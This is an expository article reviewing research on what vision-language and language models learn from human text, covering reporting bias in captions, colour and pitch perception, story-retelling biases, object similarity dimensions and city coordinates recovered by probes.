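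After this correction, spatial relations occur in an estimated 0.1% of LAION captions, negation in 0.1%, temporal relations in 0.2% and counting in 1.7%. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2%. The estimates are rough and probably a little low, since the search would miss "a room without windows" or "a dog behind a fence". Still, 0.1% of two billion captions is two million, so LAION contains many examples of spatial relations even though they are rare.

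### What the models scored

Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing tests. In the spatial test, the model sees two household objects and chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". In the counting test, it gives a number from 2 to 10. In the negation test, it sees an object with four captions of the form "a photo of a bicycle that is not red" and has to pick the only true one. In the temporal test, it decides whether a picture shows the time before or after an event. Kamath and colleagues put human accuracy at 100% on all four.

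One group of models follows CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for a caption. It learns to match each image in a batch with its own caption, using contrastive training like that used on pairs of crops. OpenCLIP is an open version trained on LAION. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo connect an image network to a language model that writes answers, and their training data are also public. The table gives, in brackets, the estimated share of a model's training texts that contain each kind of information.

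| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% (0.1%) | 60.0% (1.7%) | 13.2% (0.1%) | 59.0% (0.2%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% (4.7%) | 48.9% (6.0%) | 28.4% (1.4%) | 74.5% (0.6%) |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% (2.2%) | 83.8% (16.8%) | 41.3% (3.2%) | 80.5% (0.3%) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
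| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5% | 84.6% | 46.4% | 81.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

OpenCLIP does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". If a picture shows a red bicycle, the model rates "a bicycle that is not red" as a good match. Kamath and colleagues found that its negation score was close to 100 minus its score at recognising the attributes themselves, so a low negation score goes with good attribute recognition.

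Kamath and colleagues read the scores as evidence that models do badly at whatever their captions rarely contain. The negation column fits this explanation well, but the others fit less well. Molmo's training texts contain spatial relations about half as often as LLaVA's, yet Molmo scores 26 points higher. They point out that Molmo also trains on object coordinates, which a word search misses. OpenCLIP counts better than LLaVA-1.5 despite training on less counting data, possibly because the images in the counting test came from LAION. The models differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of frequency.

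### More data of the same kind

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examines that effect more directly. It compares how often a concept appears in collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs with how well CLIP models recognise it in tests they had no specific training for. Accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

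Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same b points. Going from 1,000 pictures of a bird species to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If the species keeps the same small share of the web, a model needs an enormous collection to recognise it well, but more data still helps.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scaling up also helps with the information that captions omit. They compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. With more computation, counting improved slowly, while negation improved very slightly and still had an error rate of around 87%. Spatial and temporal scores did not improve. If spatial relations make up 0.1% of each collection, the number of such captions rose from about 80,000 to 2 million without any benefit, so rarity alone is a poor explanation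 for the lack of improvement.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that the training method is another cause. If only one picture in a batch shows a mug and a table, the model can match it to its caption using just the words "mug" and "table", and learning what "under" means would not improve the match. Larger collections mostly add more captions that can be matched without the preposition.

They also extrapolate the trends and conclude that reaching human performance would take an intractable amount of data or computation. This adds little to the flat curves. Such trends usually have the form

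error = a · C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation. The error approaches zero but never gets there. Since Kamath and colleagues set human error at zero, no finite amount of computation would be enough on any test that follows this formula, including ordinary object recognition. The informative quantity is b, which is close to zero for spatial and temporal relations and much larger for recognising objects. They acknowledge that the trends could also change at larger scales.

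Speakers of other languages might mention what English speakers leave out. To check, Kamath and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. Compared with a model of the same design trained on English captions, it scored higher on negation (15.5% vs. 11.5%) but lower on spatial relations (27.4% vs. 30.6%), temporal relations (51.5% vs. 58.5%) and counting (23.3% vs. 43.4%). They conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things. They may well be right, but if the translated captions had the same gaps, the counting score should have been about the same instead of 20 points lower. The English model may have had an advantage from training on the test's own images. Counting the keywords in the translated captions would test their conclusion more directly.

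### Asking people for what they omit

Captions could lack negation and time because people choose not to mention them or because they are hard to put into words. Kamath and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment. They took 100 images from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, and asked online workers to caption them under one of four sets of instructions. Three came from existing projects: COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection behind Molmo. The LLaVA and PixMo instructions ask for the number and position of objects. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds of information. They then checked by hand how many of the 100 captions truly contained each kind:

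| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number of objects | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal relation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The images were the same throughout, so the instructions must have caused the large increases in negation and temporal relations. This is the paper's best evidence that the gaps come from what people choose to say. Asking only for longer captions did not fill the gaps. When workers had to write captions of at least 50 words for 50 of the images, spatial relations and counts became about twice as common, but no caption contained a negation or a temporal relation.

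Asking for temporal information, though, also leads people to add things they can't see. A photograph of a ball in the air does not show it landing, so the writer has to add that from experience. Asking for negation can lose information. Someone who remarks without prompting that a street has no cars also reveals that streets usually have them. A denial written on request may not carry that clue, because the writer can pick any of countless true denials, such as that the picture contains no parrots, which is true of nearly every picture.

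Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect enough new captions to test whether better data improve a model, so they imitated such a collection for counting. They combined 9,000 examples from TallyQA, a set of questions about the number of objects in pictures, with about 17,000 from LLaVA's usual data, so that 39% of the mixture involved counting, the same share as in the captions they had collected. Further training on this mixture raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of LLaVA's usual data.

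The difference of 3.7 points is about 19 of the 507 questions. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of that size would often differ by as much. These two answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but the result is still modest. The baseline also scores 0.9 points higher here than in the main table, a difference as large as the control's whole gain. The experiment covers only counting, and it tests a higher proportion of counting data rather than captions that people wrote under the new instructions.

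Developers increasingly have models write captions because it is cheaper than paying people. This does not remove reporting bias, since the models learned to write from human text. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data, with instructions to include counts and positions. Counting words occur in 12.4% of the data, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% involве real counting. Many of the rejected examples were wrong, with "left of" where the picture showed "right of", or an incorrect number. A model trained on these errors learns something false, rather than only missing a chance to learn, as it does when a person leaves out a number.

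### Whether models can learn the skills

In "Scale can't overcome pragmatics", Kamath and colleagues argue that models can learn these skills, but not from more of the same captions. Their table supports the claim that models can learn them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial relations, and Qwen2-VL, with only about 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3%. The developers have not fully disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether they collected spatial descriptions on purpose, but Qwen2-VL's small size makes it unlikely that scale alone was responsible. The test is easy, though, with only two objects in each picture, so a score of 98% does not guarantee good answers about a crowded street.

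LLaVA-1.5 is an exception even to the first claim. Its score on spatial relations rose from 37.6% to 61.7% when it grew from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, although its other scores hardly improved and its negation score fell. The flat curves come from CLIP-style models, whose training lets them ignore prepositions, so the curves are weak evidence about models that have to write out an answer.

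Negation remained the hardest of the four. GPT-4o scored 22.2%, slightly below guessing, despite training on an enormous amount of text containing the word "not". A shortage of negative captions therefore can't be the whole explanation. o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering, scored 64.7%. OpenAI has not published the training data for either model, but the gap suggests that part of the difficulty is applying "not" to a picture.

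These commercial models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. Three papers from 2026 still treat the same skills as open problems: *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* and *SpaceCast-Bench*, which evaluates predictive spatial reasoning. Continued research on these skills does not prove that the strongest models still fail at simple cases like those in the table.

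The design of the image network also matters. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares versions of LLaVA with different image networks. A version whose network encodes position in two dimensions did best of these on a test of spatial relations, but none of them beat the strongest open models overall.

Developers can also change the captions so that a model can no longer ignore the details. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023) did this for older models that learn to judge whether a caption fits a picture. The wrong captions in such training usually come from unrelated pictures, so they are easy to reject. *HNC* replaced them with captions that differ from a correct one in a single detail, such as "two jars" instead of "three jars". It generated over 16 million captions from existing lists of the objects, properties and relations in about 75,000 pictures. One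 of the models, ViLBERT, improved from 51.0% to 73.0% on counting, where guessing gives 50%, and from 48.3% to 66.4% over all twelve types of caption. It improved only from 48.8% to 53.0% on VALSE, a separate test of similar skills by other researchers, so the training had taught it to check details mainly in the kinds of sentence used in training.

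## Colour, threat and usefulness in text

Writers leave out what readers already know, but they include a lot about themselves. They describe how a sunset looks to human eyes, warn one another about snakes and explain what a corkscrew is for. A model trained on such text may therefore learn how people perceive things and what they want from them, as well as facts about the things themselves.

### The colour circle

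Visible light ranges in wavelength from violet at about 400 nanometres, through blue, green and yellow, to red at about 700. Violet and red are at opposite ends of this range, but violet looks more like red to people than green does, so arranging hues by how similar they look produces a circle. Purple fills the gap between violet and red. It has no wavelength of its own, because people see it only when long and short wavelengths reach the eye together.

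Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested whether language models reproduce such arrangements. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of two colours, sounds or flavours from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three example pairs with scores from human data. The researchers averaged ten ratings of every pair from each model and correlated the averages with people's judgements.

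| Sense | Stimuli, as the prompts described them | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones, in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, in decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours, as hex codes | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, in words | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments, by name | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

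The score for consonants is better than it looks, because people's ratings were noisy. When Marjieh and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at only 0.46. The researchers also turned the ratings into maps that place similar items close together, and GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel.

Using hex codes weakens this result. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Screens mix those three because human eyes have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, so the codes already describe light in human terms. Pure red is FF0000, blue is 0000FF and cyan, a blue-green, is 00FFFF. Red and blue differ in two of the three amounts, while red and cyan differ in all three. A program that only compared the numbers would place red closer to blue than to cyan, although cyan lies between them in wavelength.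 It would arrange the colours in a rough circle without having read anything about colour. The three highest scores in the table come from tests with numbers in the prompt.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, avoided this problem by using colour words. They located 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space whose distances correspond to the differences people perceive, using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They then took embeddings of the same words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all trained on text alone, and checked whether words that were close in one space were also close in the other. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the words in identical sentences, BERT's best layer reached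 0.24 and ELECTRA's reached 0.23. Simple pointwise mutual information (PMI) counts of neighbouring words reached at most 0.17.

These correlations are weak, but they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In both CIELAB and BERT, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the most distant words include "aqua" and "olive". BERT's arrangement of colours therefore also curves round to bring violet closer to the reds.

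Abdou and colleagues report a much higher score from a second test, in which a probe predicted the colour of each sample from embeddings. The probe explained about three quarters of the variation, after they subtracted its score on shuffled colours. Much of this score probably comes from how people named the samples. To represent a sample, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the words people used for it, so two similar samples would have similar averages even if the words' own embeddings were arbitrary. The PMI counts scored 0.70 to 0.72 on this test, almost as high as the language models, as one would expect if the naming accounted for most of the score.

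In language models, warm colours such as red and orange matched human perception better than blues and greens did. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier research that found people communicate warm colours more efficiently across languages. That research attributes the difference to salience, because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds are more often cool. Applying this explanation to language models is a conjecture, but it would mean that salience affects how accurately text conveys a colour as well as how often writers mention it. Colour words that occur more often in plain statements such as "The banana is yellow" did not match perception any better, so such statements seem to matter less.

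### Knowledge of eyes and knowledge of light

A model that recovers the colour circle has learned about human vision. Lights of 434 and 674 nanometres are far apart in wavelength, but they sit close together on the circle because of how the cells in the human eye respond. An animal with different eyes would arrange the same lights differently. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but hardly any red. Marjieh and colleagues compare their question to that of an explorer who finds the written archive of a vanished alien species and tries to work out how its members perceived the world. The explorer could reconstruct the aliens' colour circle and still know very little optics. Human eyes are part of the physical world, so the model has learned something true about that world, but only about how one species sees.

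Language also distorts how models treat colour. Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 name the 330 colour samples in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 made the same distinction in Russian, usually calling 18 samples *siniy* and 33 *goluboy*, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. In English, it usually called 46 samples "turquoise", compared with 15 for people. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in models that also process images. Their representations of hue form a circle, but the hues that people call "green" sit unusually close together in it.

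Models can still learn the order of the spectrum from text, which includes optics textbooks and tables of wavelengths. A current model can very probably recite the order. The experiment by Marjieh and colleagues did not test this, because they converted the wavelengths into hex codes before giving them to the models. A direct test would give a model three wavelengths and ask which two are closest in nanometres, then which two look most alike.

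Their results for pitch reflect both kinds of knowledge. The prompts gave frequencies in hertz, which are physical measurements. People hear two notes as closely related when one has twice the frequency of the other, an interval called an octave. The models' similarity ratings fell as two frequencies moved apart but jumped at exactly one octave. GPT-3's ratings therefore produced a spiral, in which notes rise in order of their physical frequency and those an octave apart lie above one another, as human judgements of similarity would place them.

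### What a model keeps when it retells a story

Psychologists use transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game, to study people's preferences for certain kinds of information. One person reads a story and retells it to the next, who does the same, and the researchers count which details remain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the material from five such studies to the version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023. The prompt asked for a shorter summary and allowed the model to omit information. They fed each summary back with the same prompt until the chain had three steps, and ran every chain five times.

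| Content that people favour | Example | Compared with | Estimated gap in share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | A running shoe can cause sprained ankles | Other negative statements and neutral ones | 52 points |
| Social information | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps | 32 points |
| Negative events | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | An upgrade to business class | 12 points |
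| Negative, social or biologically strange events | Hairs on a chin turn into spiders | Other content of invented creation myths | 8 points |
| Gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner party | The wife goes out for drinks first | 6 points |

The model favoured the same content as people in all five experiments. It also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. In one story, for example, a man took an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a language model has no evolved interest in danger or gossip, so it must have acquired these preferences from human text, where such content is common because people kept passing it on.

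The threat experiment produced the largest effect, but its result is the hardest to interpret. The model read a report on a product that a friend was thinking of buying, and a careful adviser with no special attraction to danger would also mention the sprained ankles before the smell of the fabric. In addition, most of the experiments used a single story. Five runs of one story can show that the model behaves consistently, but they provide little evidence about other stories.

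The model differed from people in some details. It retained gossip better than ordinary social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. Early in a chain, people had remembered details that broke gender stereotypes better than details that fitted them, while the model favoured the stereotypical ones from the start. Surprise apparently helps people remember a detail for a while, but that help is unnecessary when a model has the whole story in its prompt.

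Nobody appears to have repeated the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which Ghafouri and Ferrara told Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a text to the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. The texts lost emotional intensity, and morally charged negative emotion faded most. In another test, an invented news story about libraries kept an average of 8.8 of its 26 facts. Names, places and the main sum of money lasted, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear.

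This result and the earlier one can both be true, because Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked emotional tone, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted pieces of information. A model could keep the warning about sprained ankles but state it calmly. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites another experiment in which models, unlike people, showed a strong bias towards factual information.

Models that invent stories may avoid threat almost entirely. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In the standard plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The stories made real conflicts milder and contained almost no romance. Human storytellers are much more varied, so this model must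 have learned more than a general human taste for danger and gossip.

### Objects by use and by danger

People's interests also affect how they sort objects. In an odd-one-out test, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The third object affects which similarities between the other two matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

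The largest collection of such judgements covers 1,854 objects and contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. That is still less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers fit a model to predict the rest. It gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The probability that people see i and j as the matching pair, and k as the odd one out, is

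P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ) ]

where xᵢ·xⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose there is only one number, for being a tool, and that a knife and a spoon have 1 and a sword has 0. The formula then makes the sword the odd one out with a probability of 58%. If people mostly pick the spoon instead, the model needs a second number. With danger scores of 1 for the knife, 2 for the sword and 0 for the spoon, the probability that the spoon is the odd one out becomes 67%. No one has to tell the model about danger, because the dimension appears when it helps to predict people's choices.

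*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the labels researchers use for the 66 dimensions derived from human judgements. One is "weapon-related or danger-related" and another is "valuable or precious". Others concern food, drink, tools, transport, furnishings, household goods, electronics, sport, music and construction, so at least a dozen of the 66 reflect what objects can do for people or to them. Many of the rest describe appearance, such as red, round or spiky. Some labels combine the two. "Tools or elongated" could reflect a hammer's use or its shape, and the judgements alone may not show which.

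The choice of objects also affects the dimensions. All 1,854 come from THINGS, a collection of objects that English speakers can name and picture, so it includes many that they own and use. A list with 1,000 beetles would have produced more dimensions for telling beetles apart and fewer for kitchen equipment.

In a study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Du and colleagues (2025) compared the human judgements with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from language, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images. The researchers derived 66 dimensions for each model in the same way. These dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones. A model that sorts objects by how people use them will agree with people, but that agreement is not evidence that the groups exist independently of human use.

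Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement but less closely on sensory and motor ones. This suggests that models learn what a corkscrew is for more easily than what it is like to turn one. Later models have narrowed some of these gaps. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger models came closer to people's ratings of how strongly they experience things through each sense, although GPT-4o overrated hearing, touch and sensations inside the body.

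*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* links GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to its training on images, which might be expected to close the sensory gap. Marjieh and colleagues are more sceptical, because GPT-4's lead over the other models was about as large for pitch and taste, which pictures don't cover, as for colour. Better text could explain an equal improvement across these senses.

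### Pretraining or later tuning

Most of the models in these experiments had two sources of human preference. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, which produces a base model. Developers then tune it, first on example instructions with good answers and often also on human feedback, by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If a tuned model sorts objects or retells stories as people do, it may have learned this from the text or from the tuning.

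BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were not trained to follow instructions or please raters, but their colour words still showed part of the human arrangement. The basic structure therefore did not require such tuning, and the evidence favours text as its source. Tuning may still have contributed to the much higher correlations of the GPT models.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared how base and tuned models judge the similarity of objects. They asked each of 77 open models about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?", using 128 of the THINGS objects. From the answers they computed a map of the objects for each model, then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. The tuned models' maps fitted better, by a difference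 about five times its standard error. Tuning seemed to pull objects of the same category closer together. The number of parameters and training on images made little difference.

This does not establish that tuning taught the models how people group objects. A base model continues text and may treat a question as the start of a quiz or a forum post. Its answers can then be erratic and give a poor map, even if its embeddings contain the right groups. Studdiford and colleagues added the word "Answer:" for the base models, which helps but may not fully solve the problem. Probing the same model's embeddings before and after tuning would better distinguish the two explanations. The researchers compared answers instead because there is no agreed way to find which part of a model holds its knowledge of objects.

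Tuning may also make a model better at giving the answer most people would give. *SimBench* (2025) measured how well models predict the spread of people's answers to questions. Base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, and tuned models were more accurate on questions where people agreed. The human map of objects pools the choices of thousands of participants, so it mostly records what those choices have in common. A tuned model could therefore match the map better without having learned anything new about the objects.

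The source of the preferences in retold stories remains the least certain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute them to the training text, and expected later models to keep most of these biases because developers would hardly consider an interest in threats harmful enough to remove. But OpenAI had already tuned ChatGPT on human feedback by January 2023, so tuning may also have contributed. The muted emotion in the Gemini chains and the peaceful small towns of gpt-4o-mini suggest that tuning can also push stories towards calm and agreement. Researchers could test where the preferences come from by running the original stories through a base model and its tuned version, with a few neutral summaries in the prompt to show the base model the task. If the base model kept the threats and the tuned one softened them, the preference would have come from the text.

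## City coordinates recovered from text

The distance between Memphis and Nashville does not depend on human perception or interests, and writers rarely state it. But they tend to mention nearby cities together, because nearby cities usually have more to do with each other than distant ones. A model trained only on text can use this tendency to work out roughly where cities are relative to one another. Writers' interests still make some places much easier to locate than others.

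### Cities that appear together

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to recover the positions of 50 large American cities from the text of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph of a sample of three to five million words from each newspaper, published in the mid-1990s. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress these counts into 300 numbers per word. This method gives two cities similar numbers if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph names both. Finally, they placed the cities on a flat map so that cities with similar numbers lay close together.

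Each map's score is its correlation with the real map, after it has been shifted, turned and rescaled to fit as well as possible. A perfect map would score 1. The map from the *Wall Street Journal* scored 0.53, the one from the *Los Angeles Times* 0.43 and the one from the *New York Times* 0.28. These are poor maps, but people did not draw very good ones either. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on an almost blank sheet, the average of their maps scored 0.56.

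News stories often open with a city and its state, which could make two cities in Tennessee look related regardless of what else the stories said about them. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often each pair of cities appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. A map made from these direct counts scored 0.32.

*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that a map made from similarities doesn't show which way is north, because turning it upside down or reflecting it leaves every similarity unchanged. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *A MAP OF WORDS*, recovered some of this missing information by measuring how similar the embeddings of underground-station names were to those of words for compass directions. These similarities predicted the stations' real coordinates.

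The method also works on fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) applied it to *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* and recovered the approximate positions of cities in Middle-earth. Tolkien worked from maps, so his text preserves their layout. A model recovers the geography that writers had in mind, which for American newspapers is the real one.

### Latitude and longitude inside a language model

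In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for geographic coordinates inside Llama-2, a family of language models Meta released that year. They collected the names of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, ran each name through the model and recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of the name. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those numbers, and tested it on places not used in training the probe.

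| Places | Number of names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters | Proximity error, 70 billion | Proximity error with the region left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. At an R² of 0.91, the typical error is still about 30% of the places' typical distance from their average location. A probe that put every city at the centre of its country might also get a high R².

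The main threat to the result was that Llama-2 might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn one pair of coordinates for each country. The coordinates would then come from the probe rather than the language model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on places in that country. They did the same with American states and New York boroughs.

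Gurnee and Tegmark measured each place's proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives 0.5. On the world data, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe was trained without the place's country. Predictions for the missing country were usually in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model contains the layout and that the probe learns how to convert it into degrees. They concede that the model might instead store which regions places belong to, where those regions cross national borders. In New York City, the error was 0.43 when the borough was left out, so there is little evidence of a real map at that scale.

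Other checks were more favourable. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still located places of that type fairly well. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date, although nobody had trained the network to do this.

The larger model did better on all three sets, most noticeably in New York. Both sizes of Llama-2 learned from about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the smaller one, like the smaller versions of PaLM, had failed to learn something that was in its training text.

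### How word counts form a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such maps appear even in very simple models. They start from a table with a row and a column for every word. Each entry is a score close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words, which is zero when they appear together only as often as chance predicts. Their main assumption is

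p(i, j) = p(i) · p(j) · C(d)

where p(i) and p(j) are the frequencies of words i and j, p(i, j) is how often they appear near each other, and d is the distance between the things they name. C is a function that usually falls as d grows. The distance can be in miles or in months. The score then depends on d alone, so January and February have the same score as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing.

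Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of four numbers that keeps its proportions when someone multiplies it by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0):

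- Winter: 2·1 + 1·0 + 0·(−1) + 1·0 = 2
- Spring: 1·1 + 2·0 + 1·(−1) + 0·0 = 0
- Summer: 0·1 + 1·0 + 2·(−1) + 1·0 = −2
- Autumn: 1·1 + 0·0 + 1·(−1) + 2·0 = 0

The result, (2, 0, −2, 0), is twice the original list, so the eigenvalue is 2. The same calculation gives the other three:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Pattern over the year |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | Constant |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | One wave, highest in winter |
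| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | One wave, highest in spring |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | Two waves |

Word-embedding methods such as word2vec in effect keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They scale each one to length 1, multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue and use a word's entry in each result as one of its coordinates. The constant eigenvector gives every season the same number, so it does not separate them. The two waves with eigenvalue 2 give winter the coordinates (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). These are the corners of a square, in seasonal order. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, a rotated square would fit the scores equally well, so the orientation of this map is arbitrary too.

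The twelve months form a circle. A wave shifted along the calendar keeps its length, so waves are the eigenvectors of any table whose entries depend only on the interval between two items. If those entries, C, fall smoothly with distance, the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Years do not repeat, so their waves trace an open curve. On a map, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues change slowly from one side to the other.

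A pattern that rises steadily from the Pacific to the Atlantic is a rough measure of longitude. A linear probe can refine this estimate by adding shorter waves, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could read coordinates as weighted sums. Karkada and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as the probe uses more waves, though more slowly for a two-dimensional map than for a timeline.

The researchers tested the theory on embeddings they had trained on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The scores between months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as it grew, and the months formed a circle. For the 48 contiguous American states, the leading patterns resembled those the researchers calculated by assuming that scores fall with distance. Two neural models, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B, produced similar patterns. The agreement is only approximate,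 partly because of the names themselves. "May" lies apart from the other months in the simple embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the strongest pattern among the states reflected whether the model split a name into two tokens, as in "New York", so the researchers left it out.

### Deleting the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on text that mentions two months together. They describe the test as removing every sentence that mentions two months, but the experiment they report edited the table of scores instead. They set every score between two months to zero, as though the months appeared together only as often as chance would predict. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still placed the months in a circle in the right order.

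The seasons show how this is possible. In this example, each season has a companion word with the same scores: "ski" for winter, "blossom" for spring, "beach" for summer and "harvest" for autumn. Winter therefore scores 2 with "ski", 1 with "blossom" and "harvest", and 0 with "beach". Setting all the scores among the four seasons to zero lowers the eigenvalue of the two leading waves from 4 to about 3.2, but an embedding that keeps only the leading eigenvectors still puts the seasons at the corners of a square, about two-thirds as large as before. Winter and summer are still on opposite sides because winter scores highest with "ski", summer scores highest with "beach", and those two words are on opposite sides.

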